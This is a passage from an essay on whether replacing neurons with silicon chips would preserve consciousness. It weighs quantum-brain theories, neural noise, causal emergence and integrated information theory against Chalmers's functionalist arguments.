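Supporters of Orch OR often point to anaesthetic gases, which might remove consciousness by acting on microtubules. Khan and colleagues tested this with epothilone B, a cancer drug that stabilises microtubules and reaches the brain. They gave eight male rats the anaesthetic isoflurane in repeated sessions, before and after an injection of epothilone B, and timed how long each rat took to lose the ability to turn over when placed on its back. The people timing the rats didn't know when they had received the injection.

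After the injection, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds), and seven of the eight were slower. The difference was large compared with the variation between rats.

However, every rat had its drug-free sessions first, so the rats might simply have become used to isoflurane. Four other rats that never received epothilone were also 69 seconds slower by the end of a longer series of sessions. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could account for at most about 40 seconds in the main experiment, and some of their estimates suggested no tolerance. But when they left out eight outlying measurements, the confidence interval shrank to between 13 and 43 seconds. Forty seconds of tolerance could explain nearly all of that range. A control group on the same schedule without the drug would have made the result much more convincing.

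Later work gives some support to the drug effect. *Conscious active inference II*, a 2025 paper from the same laboratory, cites a mouse study as dramatic confirmation that microtubule drugs interact with isoflurane. *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a 2026 critical review, reports that a study using different microtubule drugs broadly replicated and extended the rat result. The evidence from people is weaker. Khan and colleagues describe cancer patients who had taken such drugs and needed more opioids during surgery, but not more anaesthetic.

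Even a solid drug effect wouldn't show that microtubules contain quantum states that matter for consciousness. Neurons use microtubules to transport materials, including some that synapses need, so a drug that alters microtubules could change how neurons signal through entirely classical processes. Khan and colleagues accept that a classical explanation is possible. The drug might also have changed how fast the rats took in the gas by affecting their breathing.

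Other experiments test for quantum effects in microtubules directly. When ultraviolet light excites a microtubule, the energy can hop from one part of the protein to another. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (2026) cites measurements in which the energy travelled about 6.6 nanometres in microtubules in solution. The distance fell to 5.6 nanometres with the anaesthetic etomidate and 5.8 with isoflurane.

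The effect on energy transfer appears to be real, but the energy travels only about a quarter of the width of one microtubule. The experimenters also had to supply the ultraviolet light. Many molecules transfer light energy by quantum processes, and anaesthetics could disturb this transfer even if it has nothing to do with consciousness. *Quantum theories of consciousness* proposes a better test, comparing many anaesthetics at different doses to see whether the stronger ones disturb the microtubules more. So far, only computer models have shown this pattern.

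Khan and colleagues also cite an experiment on the anaesthetic xenon that would be harder to explain classically. In mice, xenon isotopes whose nuclei have spin, a quantum property, were less effective than isotopes without it. Spin normally makes almost no difference to an atom's chemistry. If other laboratories confirm this result, anaesthesia may well involve a process sensitive to spin. That process could be a single chemical reaction, though, and wouldn't need quantum states that last for milliseconds or extend across neurons.

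### Could a chip reproduce useful coherence?

If Orch OR's critics are wrong and microtubules do perform standard quantum computations, an ordinary computer could still calculate the probability of every result, because ordinary computers can compute anything that quantum computers can. But it might take far too long. Describing a superposition of just 300 two-state proteins may take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. If ordinary computers were too slow, the surgeons would need quantum chips. Engineers already make quantum bits from silicon, although they have to keep them extremely cold.

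Entangled neurons would seem even harder to replace. Aaronson describes a game that shows what entanglement can do. Two players who can't communicate each receive a random 0 or 1, and each answers with a 0 or a 1. They win if their answers match, unless both received a 1, in which case their answers must differ. Without entanglement, they can win at most 75 per cent of the time, but if they share entangled particles, they can win about 85 per cent.

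Two ordinary chips could therefore stand in for two entangled neurons, but only if the chips were connected. Players who can tell each other what they received can win every time, or choose to win exactly 85 per cent of the time. Signals travel much faster between chips than between neurons, so the chips would have plenty of time to coordinate.

This wouldn't be enough halfway through the surgery. If a chip replaced one of two entangled neurons while the other was still alive, the chip would have to be entangled with the remaining neuron. Chalmers would also have to revise his definition of functional organisation more than correlated noise already requires, because the joint state of entangled parts can't be specified by describing each part separately.

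### Is the brain uncomputable?

Penrose also claims that the result of a collapse in the brain is neither random nor computable. If so, no computer could reproduce it, even with a random-number generator that matched the probabilities, because the results would follow an uncomputable pattern. Chalmers can reply, as he does to uncomputability in general, that his principle still holds for any isomorph that exists, but if Penrose is right, no computer could be an isomorph of the brain.

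His argument for uncomputability comes from mathematics. Aaronson summarises it roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a machine *M* judges whether mathematical statements are true. It may answer "I don't know", but it never makes a mistake.
2. Using the machine's program, a mathematician can construct a statement that in effect means "*M* will never affirm this statement".
3. If *M* affirmed the statement, it would be making a mistake, so it never does.
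4. The statement is therefore true, and the mathematician can see this although *M* can't affirm it.
5. So the mathematician isn't a machine like *M*.

The argument compares mathematicians, who make mistakes, with a machine that never does. The fourth step also requires the mathematician to know that *M* never makes a mistake, and it isn't clear how anyone could know this about a complicated machine. Aaronson adds that the same reasoning seems to work on people. Penrose can't consistently affirm the statement "Penrose will never affirm this statement", although everyone else can see that it's true.

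Physics offers little support either. Penrose's argument requires an uncomputable process in nature, and he looks for it in a future theory that combines quantum mechanics with gravity. Aaronson sees no theoretical or empirical reason to expect such a process. The physical laws known so far allow a computer to simulate how a system changes, given its starting state and enough time.

Even if brains were uncomputable, it's unclear what that would have to do with experience. Aaronson asks whether a computer that could solve uncomputable problems would perceive the redness of red any better than an ordinary one. Penrose's theory also wouldn't rule out every artificial brain, because if uncomputable collapses happen in microtubules, engineers might be able to build another device in which they happen.

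### Quantum mathematics without a quantum brain

Some researchers apply the mathematics of quantum mechanics to the brain without needing any quantum effects in it. *Derivation of a Schrödinger Equation for Single Neurons Through Stochastic Neural Dynamics* (Ghose, 2024) starts from a standard model in which a neuron's voltage drifts and noise perturbs it. Ghose argues that this noise gives rise to an "emergent" version of Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics.

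The approach resembles one that the mathematician Edward Nelson published in 1966. Let *P* be the probability of each voltage, and let *S* describe how that probability flows from some voltages to others. Nelson's method combines them into a single wave:

ψ = √*P* × e^(i*S*/*ĥ*)

With further assumptions about the noise, ψ obeys an equation of the same form as Schrödinger's. In Ghose's equation, a new "neuronal constant", *ĥ*, replaces Planck's constant. In 2025, Ghose and the neuroscientist Dimitris Pinotsis related noisy FitzHugh–Nagumo equations, a simplified model of how neurons fire, to an equation of this kind.

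Ghose derives his result from classical diffusion and calls the resulting behaviour "quantum-like", so it isn't evidence for a quantum brain, although he presents it as a fundamental challenge to the standard view of neurons. *Testing quantum-like markers in neural dynamics* (2025), which cites his paper with Pinotsis, uses the same term in its title. In the model Ghose starts from, the voltage has a definite value at every moment, even if nobody knows it, so a surgeon could measure that value and set a chip to match.

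Psychologists borrow quantum mathematics in a similar way. *Quantum and quantum-like effects across neuroscience* (Wiest and Gupta, 2026) describes about 30 years of research that uses quantum probability theory to model human judgements that look irrational by classical standards. For example, people may answer two survey questions differently if they get them in the reverse order. The theory represents this well because the order of quantum measurements can also affect their results. Ordinary computers can run such models, so they don't count against a silicon copy.

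### Why nobody can copy an unknown quantum state

A quantum state is harder to copy than a voltage. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a superposition α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β determine the chances of measuring 0 or 1. Measuring the qubit gives only 0 or 1 and destroys the rest of the information about α and β.

The no-cloning theorem states that no machine can take a qubit in an unknown state and produce two qubits that are both in that state. Suppose a machine copies 0 and 1 correctly, turning |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine acts on each part of a superposition separately. It therefore turns α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into

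α|00⟩ + β|11⟩

But two real copies would be in the state

α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩

If α and β are equal, measuring two real copies gives different results half the time, whereas measuring the machine's two qubits always gives the same result for both. A machine that copies 0 and 1 correctly therefore fails on superpositions.

Aaronson argues that if a person's behaviour depended on unknown quantum states in the brain, nobody could exactly duplicate that brain, however good the technology. Chaos might, for example, amplify the effects of those states on ion channels. He doesn't claim that brains are like this, but he thinks current science can't rule it out.

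The theorem rules out copying an unknown quantum state, but not learning the rules by which states change. Physicists can't copy the unknown quantum state of a radium nucleus, but they know its chance of decaying in the next year because they have watched many other nuclei. Similarly, surgeons could learn how likely a type of synapse is to release its transmitter under various conditions, and build a chip with the same probabilities. Aaronson himself thinks it might be possible to make a digital "mockup" of a person that fooled close friends for decades, even if its responses eventually differed from the original's.

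### Which switches would this rule out?

If unknown quantum states matter, the surgeons can't use exact state copying, which requires the neurons and the silicon to be in corresponding states at the same time. They also can't give both circuits exactly the same input. If a photon's unknown quantum state affects what a neuron does, the photon can go to the neuron or to the chip, but no machine can make a second photon in the same state for the other.

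Several other designs would still work. A free-running backup only needs to match the neurons' probabilities, although it would start in a slightly different state and then drift away from them. The silicon could also follow the neurons' chance events until the flip, as long as it needed only their visible results. For instance, a sensor can record that a vesicle has opened without undoing the opening.

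The laws of physics would even allow the surgeons to transfer an unknown state exactly. In quantum teleportation, a sender and a receiver first share entangled particles. The sender then measures a quantum system, destroying its state, and the receiver uses the result and the entangled particles to recreate that state elsewhere. This doesn't violate the no-cloning theorem because there is never more than one copy. Dancing Qualia needs only one flip, so it wouldn't matter that the neurons lost their state in the process. However, the silicon part would have to contain qubits, and nobody knows how to teleport the state of living tissue.

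The theorem applies equally to a backup made of living neurons, so it can't show that silicon is the wrong material for consciousness. Fading Qualia is even less vulnerable to this objection, because it doesn't need two working copies of the same circuit.

### When there are no right probabilities

Aaronson's most unusual suggestion could be a problem even for a chip that only has to match probabilities. He distinguishes ordinary quantum chance, where physics gives definite odds, from Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, where nobody can work out reliable odds. He suggests that some quantum states may have survived undisturbed since the early universe, and that no measurement could reveal the probabilities of their effects. He calls qubits in these states "freebits". If freebits influenced the brain, no outside observer could predict even the probabilities of a person's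 decisions.

The surgeons could still have something to copy if freebits exist, because freebits would reach the brain from outside, for example in photons left over from the early universe, and so can count as part of its input. A chip would then need to respond to each possible input with the same probabilities as the neuron. The chips would be exposed to the same kind of uncertainty, so the person's behaviour might be just as unpredictable as before the surgery.

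Aaronson is himself sceptical of the freebit picture and lists several ways it could fail. The brain would have to amplify a quantum event within a reasonable time, and he suggests that ten seconds would be fine but a year would be too long. Simulations by Nolte and colleagues make the speed plausible. However, the event also mustn't leave other large traces that an observer could use to predict its effect on the brain, and its cause mustn't be something ordinary and measurable, such as the settings of a laser that emitted a photon. Nobody has found a quantum event in the brain that meets all these conditions.

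The answer depends largely on whether the brain has what Aaronson calls a "clean digital abstraction layer". This is a set of large-scale features that contain everything relevant to memory and thought, and that an ordinary digital computation can model accurately. Quantum events would affect these features only as noise with fixed probabilities. If the brain has such a layer, surgeons could copy it without copying any unknown quantum states. Aaronson considers it an open question whether brains work this way. He takes no position on what replacing neurons with chips would do to a person's experience.

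## How much detail must the replacement preserve?

Aaronson's open question, whether the brain has large-scale features that contain everything relevant to memory and thought, also affects how closely the surgeons' chips must match the neurons they replace. Chalmers requires the copy to match the brain only at a level of description detailed enough to determine what the person can do and is disposed to do. If finer detail doesn't affect these dispositions, the chips can ignore it. This is the main reply to the noise objection, but it works only if the brain has such a level well above its molecules, which several philosophers and neuroscientists doubt.

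### How noise washes out fine detail

Chalmers gives the reply in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, where he answers a slightly different objection. His definition of computation covers systems with discrete states, such as on and off, but some quantities in the brain, such as voltage, vary continuously, so a critic could say that a digital simulation must miss something.

Chalmers answers that a digital simulation can follow a continuous process as accurately as anyone requires. Chaos might still magnify the remaining error, but he finds it implausible that a mind works properly only if the tenth decimal place of some quantity is right, since background noise would mean such precision was "washed out". The simulation may not do exactly what the brain would have done on a given occasion, but it will do something the brain might have done with slightly different noise.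 Chalmers thinks defenders of artificial intelligence need nothing more.

Suppose a neuron fires if its voltage is above a threshold at a certain moment, and noise typically shifts the voltage by 0.5 millivolts. A simulation whose voltage is wrong by 10⁻¹⁰ millivolts will disagree with the neuron only if the threshold falls between the true voltage and the simulated one, which happens at most about once in 12 billion such moments. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so some simulated cell will soon fire when the original would not have, and the difference will spread. The error therefore changes which events occur but barely changes the probability of any event.

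Chalmers can thus accept the drift that Aides describes. But his claim that the simulation does what the brain *might* have done is too weak. If someone only rarely calls the basketball players' uniforms washed out, a simulation that said so every evening would be a bad copy, even though it would always say something that person might have said. A stochastic isomorph must also have the right transition probabilities. The washing-out argument covers this stronger requirement too, because a tiny error barely changes the probabilities.

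The argument doesn't show that a copy can do without noise. The cells that Dorval and White studied stopped producing their normal oscillations when the replacement current had no noise. The copy needs the right kind of noise, but it doesn't have to reproduce the original's exact fluctuations.

If continuous quantities turned out to matter, Chalmers could extend his definition to include them, and the surgeons could use analogue parts. He concedes that his view would be false if our mental abilities depended on infinite precision in such quantities.

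### Schonbein's argument from noise

In *Cognition and the Power of Continuous Dynamical Systems* (2005), the philosopher Whit Schonbein argues that, because of noise, being analogue doesn't make a brain more powerful than a digital computer. In theory, an artificial neural network whose connection strengths had infinitely many digits could solve problems that no digital computer can, because a single connection could store an endless list of answers. But with noise of about one part in a thousand, only the first ten binary digits are usable (2¹⁰ is 1,024), and the rest of the list is lost. Schonbein concludes that noise reduces such a network's computational power to that of a machine with a fixed number of states, or less.

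One reply is that noise is random, so the useful information doesn't stop at any particular digit. Schonbein answers that a system can't rely on digits that are right only some of the time.

Chalmers and Schonbein both assume that noise destroys fine precision, but they draw different conclusions. Schonbein's conclusion is about which problems a network can solve, and it would be true even if no machine could be conscious. It still helps Chalmers, because a critic who says the brain is noisy can't easily also claim that infinitely precise quantities make the brain's workings uncomputable.

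Schonbein also considers the suggestion that noise is a necessary part of thinking. He objects that we explain people's actions by their beliefs and desires, and noise plays no part in these explanations. For example, someone goes to the shop because she wants milk and believes the shop sells it. If noise were essential to her decision, he argues, we couldn't state any general rule about what people with such beliefs and desires do.

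This objection is weaker, because a general rule can describe what people *usually* do. Noise can even fit into an explanation based on beliefs and desires. Someone who wants to win at rock-paper-scissors has a good reason to choose unpredictably, and noise in her brain could help her do it. Štukelj (2020), in *Significance of Neural Noise*, argues that much of what scientists once dismissed as neural noise is important to how nervous systems work. He also rejects the premise that brains compute with continuous signals, partly because it doesn't fit how neuroscientists use the idea of noise in explanations.

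### Random at one level and not at another

Aides's objection requires the brain to be indeterministic, but whether a system counts as random can depend on how finely someone describes it. List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent Chance*, use a rule that changes a number between 0 and 1 in a fixed way at each step, much like the doubling rule that illustrated Werndl's result.

If every starting number is equally likely, recording only whether each number is above or below a half produces a sequence that behaves like fair coin tosses. Finer records don't remove the randomness. With eight equal intervals instead of two, each interval is still followed by one of two intervals with equal probability.

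List and Pivato reject the view, which many philosophers would hold, that these probabilities only reflect our ignorance of the exact number. They count a probability as mere ignorance if knowing the complete past, *described at the same level*, would turn it into 0 or 1. Suppose a gambler has thrown two dice behind a screen. Your 1 in 36 probability for a pair of ones reflects ignorance, because the dice have already landed. Before the throw, the history of the dice and the table left the result open, so the 1 in 36 was an objective chance at that level. Someone could object that the positions of all the molecules had already settled the result, but List and Pivato reply that this mixes two levels of description.

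A coarser description can also remove randomness. If someone puts a few drops of blue dye into a tank of still water, every collision between molecules might follow deterministic laws. Under a microscope, each dye particle wanders at random because water molecules keep hitting it. But across the whole tank, the dye spreads smoothly, and a simple equation predicts its concentration.

If List and Pivato are right, neurons could have real chances of firing even in a deterministic universe. That would make it easier for Aides to say that the brain is indeterministic. But it would help Chalmers just as much, because the chips have to match the chances at the level of neurons. The surgeons could measure those chances without knowing whether physics is deterministic.

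Kinney (2021), in *Blocking an Argument for Emergent Chance*, objects that an influential argument of this kind depends on a particular way of relating coarse events to fine ones, and proposes another. Chalmers doesn't need to settle this dispute, because two circuits with the same probabilities at the level of neurons will tend to behave alike whether or not those probabilities count as objective chances.

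However, List and Pivato's test gives an awkward result for pseudo-random chips. If a chip's generator has 128 bits of memory, a record of a few hundred spikes and silences may be compatible with only one starting value. The chip's complete history at the level of spikes would then allow only one future, even if nobody could work it out. List and Pivato's own rule avoids this problem because its starting number can have infinitely many digits.

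### Effective information and the eight-state example

A coarse description might even give a better account of cause and effect than a fine one. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, argue for this with a measure called effective information. (Tononi also founded integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness.) To calculate it, put a system into each of its *n* possible states equally often and see how much the choice of state affects what comes next:

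effective information = (1/*n*) × the sum, over all states *i*, of *D*(*pᵢ*, *q*)

Here *pᵢ* is the set of probabilities for the next state when the system starts in state *i*, and *q* is the average of these sets over all starting states. *D* measures in bits how much *pᵢ* differs from *q*. It is the sum, over all possible next states, of each state's probability in *pᵢ* multiplied by log₂ of the ratio of its probability in *pᵢ* to its probability in *q*. If every starting state gives the same probabilities for the next state, effective information is zero.

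*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) gives an example of a system with eight states. From any of the first seven, the next state is equally likely to be any of those seven, including the current one. The eighth state always leads back to itself.

1. Start the system in each state with probability 1/8. After one step, each of the first seven states has probability 7 × 1/8 × 1/7 = 1/8, and so does the eighth.
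2. If the system starts in one of the first seven, each of the seven possible next states has probability 1/7 instead of the average 1/8. The difference *D* is log₂(8/7), or about 0.193 bits.
3. If the system starts in the eighth state, its next state is certain, so *D* is log₂ 8, or 3 bits.
4. The average is (7 × 0.193 + 3) / 8 ≈ 0.54 bits.

If we treat the first seven states as one, the system has two states, and each always leads to itself. If it starts in each with probability 1/2, *D* is log₂ 2, or 1 bit, for both. Effective information has risen from 0.54 bits to 1 bit, even though the coarser description contains less detail. Hoel and his colleagues call such a rise causal emergence. It happens here because the finer description includes random movement among the seven states that doesn't affect whether the system leaves them.

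Neurons might be similar. Hoel describes a spike as a coarse state that many patterns of open ion channels can produce. The 2013 paper includes a model of nine noisy, neuron-like units in three groups. When Hoel and colleagues treated each group as one unit and combined pairs of time steps, effective information rose from 0.59 to 3.51 bits.

Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, objects to the way the comparison changes the probabilities. He thinks the probability of a coarse state should be the sum of the probabilities of the fine states in it. If each of the eight states has probability 1/8, the group of seven should start with probability 7/8, not 1/2. The average for the coarse description is then

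7/8 × log₂(8/7) + 1/8 × log₂ 8 ≈ 0.54 bits

which is exactly the same as for the fine description. The whole gain comes from raising the starting probability of the eighth state from 1/8 to 1/2. Hoel defends giving equal weight to whatever states a description includes, and compares this to assigning treatments at random in a trial. *Consilience in Causation* reports that more than a dozen other measures of causation can also be higher for a coarse description, so the effect isn't peculiar to one formula.

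Chalmers needs the coarse level to leave out nothing that affects what the system goes on to do at that level. He doesn't need it to have more causal power than the fine level, so he doesn't have to take a side. The eight-state example meets his requirement on Aaronson's way of counting, because grouping the seven states loses no information about whether the system will be in the eighth.

Other groupings do lose information. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) compares two ways of grouping the states of a small noisy network. One raises effective information from 1.15 to 1.55 bits, and the other reduces it to 0.18. According to *Quantifying emergent complexity*, most possible groupings are bad, such as a random grouping of a computer's logic gates.

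### The case against a clean level

Engineers build computers in layers so that one program can run on many machines and programmers can ignore the exact voltages in the transistors. In *Is the mind a program?* (2024), Euan McLean doubts that the brain is divided this way. He argues that there was no evolutionary pressure to keep a mind's "software" separate from its "hardware", because no animal has ever needed to move its mind to another brain. A program that captured everything relevant about a mind might therefore have to include a great deal of cell biology.

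The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has a more specific reason to think that small-scale biology matters. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), he tries to explain experience as growing out of metabolism, the chemical activity by which cells get energy and maintain themselves. This activity takes place in water at the scale of nanometres, where matter behaves very differently from the parts of an ordinary machine. Molecules constantly move at random, and large ones change shape without anything driving them. Cells work by steering this "molecular storm". A chip might send the same spikes as a neuron without doing anything similar inside.

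*Minds, machines, and molecules* calls this view fine-grained functionalism because it explains experience by what a system does, but at a very small scale. It also argues that some existing molecular machines meet Godfrey-Smith's conditions. If so, his view may rule out ordinary silicon chips without ruling out artificial minds. Rosenberg (2018) argues in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?* that Godfrey-Smith fails to explain experience this way, largely because of what metabolism is like and how it divides into modules.

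In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), the philosopher Rosa Cao argues that what a neuron does is much harder to copy than thought experiments suggest. Besides adding up inputs and sending all-or-nothing spikes, neurons respond to many chemicals, change their own properties, and interact with glia, the other main type of cell in the brain. Some neurons, for example, release nitric oxide, a gas that passes through membranes and can affect cells they have no synapse with. The more of these functions a replacement has to perform, the fewer materials it could be made from. Cao's argument makes Chalmers's requirement that a replacement perform "precisely the same local function" much more demanding, though it doesn't prove that silicon can't meet it.

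Tomer Fekete and Shimon Edelman (2012) argue in *The (Lack of) Mental Life of Some Machines* that the right level of description can't depend on an observer's choice, because a system's experience doesn't depend on who is looking at it. They conclude that a digital computer simulating a network of neurons shares only part of the network's organisation. In their view, if a machine can be conscious at all, it must be an analogue system that changes continuously in time.

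Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *On biological and artificial consciousness*. They argue that the brain's levels are inseparable because activity at each scale depends on activity at the others, and that this interdependence helps the brain save energy. They also say brains combine discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous processes, such as changes in electric fields and chemical concentrations. On their view, no program running on top of the biology could contain everything that matters.

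### Does averaging over the detail change the probabilities?

Many of these claims are easier to assess one detail at a time, by asking whether averaging over that detail changes the transition probabilities at the higher level. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) uses a similar condition, which measures how far a coarse description fails to reproduce the system's coarse-level behaviour.

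In Hoel's example, averaging over the seven states changes nothing, because none of them can lead to the eighth. Suppose instead that state 7 has an even chance of jumping to the eighth state, and otherwise jumps to one of the first seven at random. Knowing that the system is in state 7 would then help to predict what it will do. But moves within the group are still random, so if the system starts at a random place in the group, you can't tell from its past in the group which state it is in. At each step, it has a 1 in 14 chance of leaving. A copy with no equivalent of state 7 would have the right probabilities at the higher level if it also had a 1 in 14 chance of leaving the group at each step.

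Effective information can't replace this check. In the changed example, it is still higher for the coarse description (0.81 bits) than for the detailed one (0.57 bits), even though the grouped states no longer all behave alike.

Averaging fails if the detail lasts. Suppose a synapse releases transmitter in response to 20 per cent of spikes when a certain protein is in one form and 60 per cent when it is in another. If the two forms are equally common, the average is 40 per cent. The surgeons replace the synapse with a chip that always has a 40 per cent chance of release. Whether this works depends on how long the protein keeps its form:

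| | Form changes at random before every spike | Form lasts for many spikes | Chip with a fixed 40 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release on both of two spikes | 16% | 20% | 16% |
| No release on any of ten spikes | 0.6% | 5.4% | 0.6% |

If the form changes before every spike, the chip behaves with exactly the same probabilities as the synapse. If the form lasts, the synapse is about nine times as likely as the chip to stay silent for ten spikes in a row, and the receiving cell could respond to the difference. A detail that affects several synapses at once can also matter, because averaging each synapse separately would leave out the correlation between them.

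Chalmers's reply succeeds when averaging leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the rest of the brain then receives each possible series of signals with the same probability as before, and the person is just as likely as before to say, do or judge anything. If averaging changes the probabilities, the chip isn't a stochastic isomorph at the level that fixes the person's dispositions, so the principle of organisational invariance doesn't apply to it. The surgeons then need a finer replacement. In the example, they could give the chip an extra internal state for the protein's form, with the right chances of switching between the two forms. They wouldn't have to copy the protein's atoms unless those made a further lasting difference.

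Whether the chip must reproduce Godfrey-Smith's molecular storm therefore depends on how the storm affects spikes. If molecular collisions affect spikes only by giving each channel a certain chance of opening, the chip can reproduce that chance without a storm. If the storm leaves lasting changes that affect later spikes, the chip has to include those changes.

*Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022) argues that trade-offs between energy and information undermine the idea that the same mind could run on any material. A chip and a neuron can use very different amounts of energy and still have the same transition probabilities. But if a shortage of energy changes how a neuron fires, the chip must reproduce that change, even if its own power supply is fine.

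Probabilistic bisimulation partly answers Fekete and Edelman's worry about observers. It groups states together only if they have the same chances of moving into each group. Any system with finitely many states has exactly one coarsest grouping of this kind that keeps states with different outputs apart. The system's own probabilities determine this grouping, but someone still has to decide what counts as an output.

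Milinkovic and Aru's claim would most weaken the replacement argument if it meant that no grouping above the level of molecules passes the test. A silicon copy would then have to track billions of molecules in every cell, which might be impossible in practice. But interaction between scales isn't enough to show that every such grouping fails. The synapse's protein affects spikes, and spikes might in turn affect the protein, yet one extra state in the chip could capture the whole interaction.

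A critic could accept that a detail makes no difference to any higher-level probability and still believe it matters to experience. The test can't rule this out, but the critic would have to answer the Dancing Qualia argument.

### What is known about real neurons

Neuroscientists have shown that a model of a neuron can omit much of the molecular detail, at least for some purposes. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the squid's giant axon with only four changing quantities: the voltage and three numbers for how easily ions could cross the membrane. From these they calculated that a spike should travel at 18.8 metres per second, and they measured 21.2. Their equations didn't include individual channels, which nobody had yet observed.

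Simple models can also predict much of what a cortical neuron does. In 2006, Renaud Jolivet and colleagues injected fluctuating currents into 24 neurons in slices of rat cortex. Their model added up the recent input and fired when the total reached a threshold that rose after each spike. With strongly fluctuating currents, it predicted up to 75 per cent of the spikes to within 2 milliseconds. Some of the remaining error came from the neurons' unreliability, which no model could predict. But they injected the current directly into the cell body, so the experiment bypassed most of the branches and synapses that make a neuron's computation complex.

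With those branches included, imitating a neuron looks much harder. In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one large cortical neuron. They needed a network with five to eight layers to match it at millisecond resolution, but only one hidden layer after they removed one type of receptor from the simulated neuron. This supports Cao's view that neurons have demanding roles, but it also suggests that a computer can fill at least the part of the role that the simulation included.

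Some of the details that critics mention do change a neuron's firing probabilities. Active neurons produce weak electric fields in the surrounding fluid, and a chip connected only to a neuron's synapses would miss them. Costas Anastassiou and colleagues (2011) applied fields about as strong as natural ones to neurons in slices of rat cortex. The fields changed the voltage inside the cells by less than half a millivolt, yet they noticeably affected when the cells fired, especially when the fields varied slowly. A good replacement would therefore have to sense these fields, and probably produce them too.

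Hunger has a similar effect. In 2022, Zahid Padamsey and colleagues reported that when mice had too little food for a few weeks, neurons in their visual cortex used 29 per cent less energy at their synapses. The neurons fired about as often as before, but they responded less selectively to the tilt of a pattern, and the mice became worse at telling similar patterns apart. So metabolism affects what the mouse can see, but in this case much of the effect came through quantities that a chip could represent, such as weaker synaptic currents and a resting voltage closer to the firing threshold.

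A detail may also matter only under some conditions. A small circuit of neurons in crabs and lobsters produces a steady rhythm that helps move food through the stomach. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of such a circuit and found that very different combinations of channels and synapses could produce nearly the same rhythm. These differences could easily seem irrelevant at an ordinary temperature, but when Lamont Tang and colleagues (2012) warmed real crab circuits above about 23°C, the rhythms broke down in different ways in different animals. A copy that matched the rhythm only at one temperature could have the wrong dispositions.

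Attila Szücs and colleagues (2000) put an electronic neuron into a circuit of this kind. They built it from analogue electronics, based on a few simple equations, and connected it in both directions to living lobster neurons whose rhythm they had disrupted. The mixed circuit recovered its characteristic rhythm, whether the electronic neuron's own activity was regular or irregular. The device left out almost all of a real neuron's chemistry, so most of that chemistry wasn't needed for this rhythm during the experiment. Nobody has done a comparable test in the cortex, where a replacement might have to learn, respond to hormones and work alongside its neighbours for years.

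## Could noise or indeterminism itself matter to consciousness?

Suppose the surgeons' chips match every transition probability of the neurons they replace, including the effects of any details that last long enough to influence later spikes. Someone could still hold that experience depends on how much randomness the physical parts contain, or on its source. Noise has this kind of role in integrated information theory. Someone could also hold that consciousness influences what happens in the brain, perhaps through effects that look like noise, and that well-made chips would prevent this.

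### How integrated information theory treats noise

Integrated information theory, or IIT, identifies an experience with the way the physical parts of a system constrain one another. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, start from the transition probabilities of the physical units and give no further role to what the units are made of. Roughly, the calculation goes like this:

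1. Take a set of units and work out how strongly its present state determines its own next state and points back to its previous one.
2. Cut the set into parts in every possible way and find its weakest link. The loss from that cut is the set's integrated information.
3. Do the same for overlapping sets, and for larger and smaller units. Only the set with the highest value is conscious.

For the next state, the first step uses the formula

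*p* × log₂(*p* / *q*)

where *p* is the probability of a particular next state, given the present one, and *q* is its average probability over all possible present states. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2023), in *System Integrated Information*, apply this to four two-state units that follow fixed rules. There are 16 possible states, so *p* is 1, *q* is 1/16, and the result is 4. If one of the units follows its rule only 60 per cent of the time, the result falls to just under 2. They concluded that a system has to be highly deterministic to score well.

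Three of the same researchers have since changed this. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026), in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, argue that a system with only one possible next state has no alternatives, and so can't make a difference to itself. They add a second quantity, −log₂ *p*, which is zero when the next state is certain, and use whichever of the two is smaller. For a single unit that keeps its present state with probability *p*, the results are:

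| Chance of keeping its state, *p* | 2023 formula | 2026 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.744 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the four-unit example, the new formula gives the deterministic system zero and the noisy one about 0.74, reversing the earlier ranking. The theory is weak evidence that consciousness needs noise, because its implications about determinism changed this much in three years.

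The new formula doesn't require the laws of physics to be indeterministic. Mayner and colleagues say that alternatives can also arise when many small-scale states count as one large-scale state, or when the system's surroundings fluctuate. But for a single step at the finest scale, the formula uses the actual state of the surroundings. A pseudo-random generator in a definite state then leaves the chip with only one possible next state, so the chip scores zero. A chip with objectively random noise could score higher, even if no practical test could tell the two apart. This conclusion is tentative, because the pseudo-random chip might have alternatives under a coarser description.

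Where the pseudo-random chip scores lower under IIT, this doesn't contradict organisational invariance, because the chip isn't strictly a stochastic isomorph of a truly random neuron.

### Why a simulated brain might score low

How the units are connected can matter far more than how noisy they are. Albantakis and colleagues compared networks of six equally noisy units. They added up the integrated information in each network's internal structure, a total they call Φ (phi) and treat as the quantity of consciousness. A ring in which each unit copied its neighbour had a Φ of 7.65, while a densely connected lattice had 11,452. A network in which everything passed through one unit split into a pair and four single units instead of forming one whole.

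An ordinary computer might break up in a similar way, since it passes data through a processor a little at a time. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) predicts that a computer would break up into many small pieces whatever program it ran. But on the same account of IIT, a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are.

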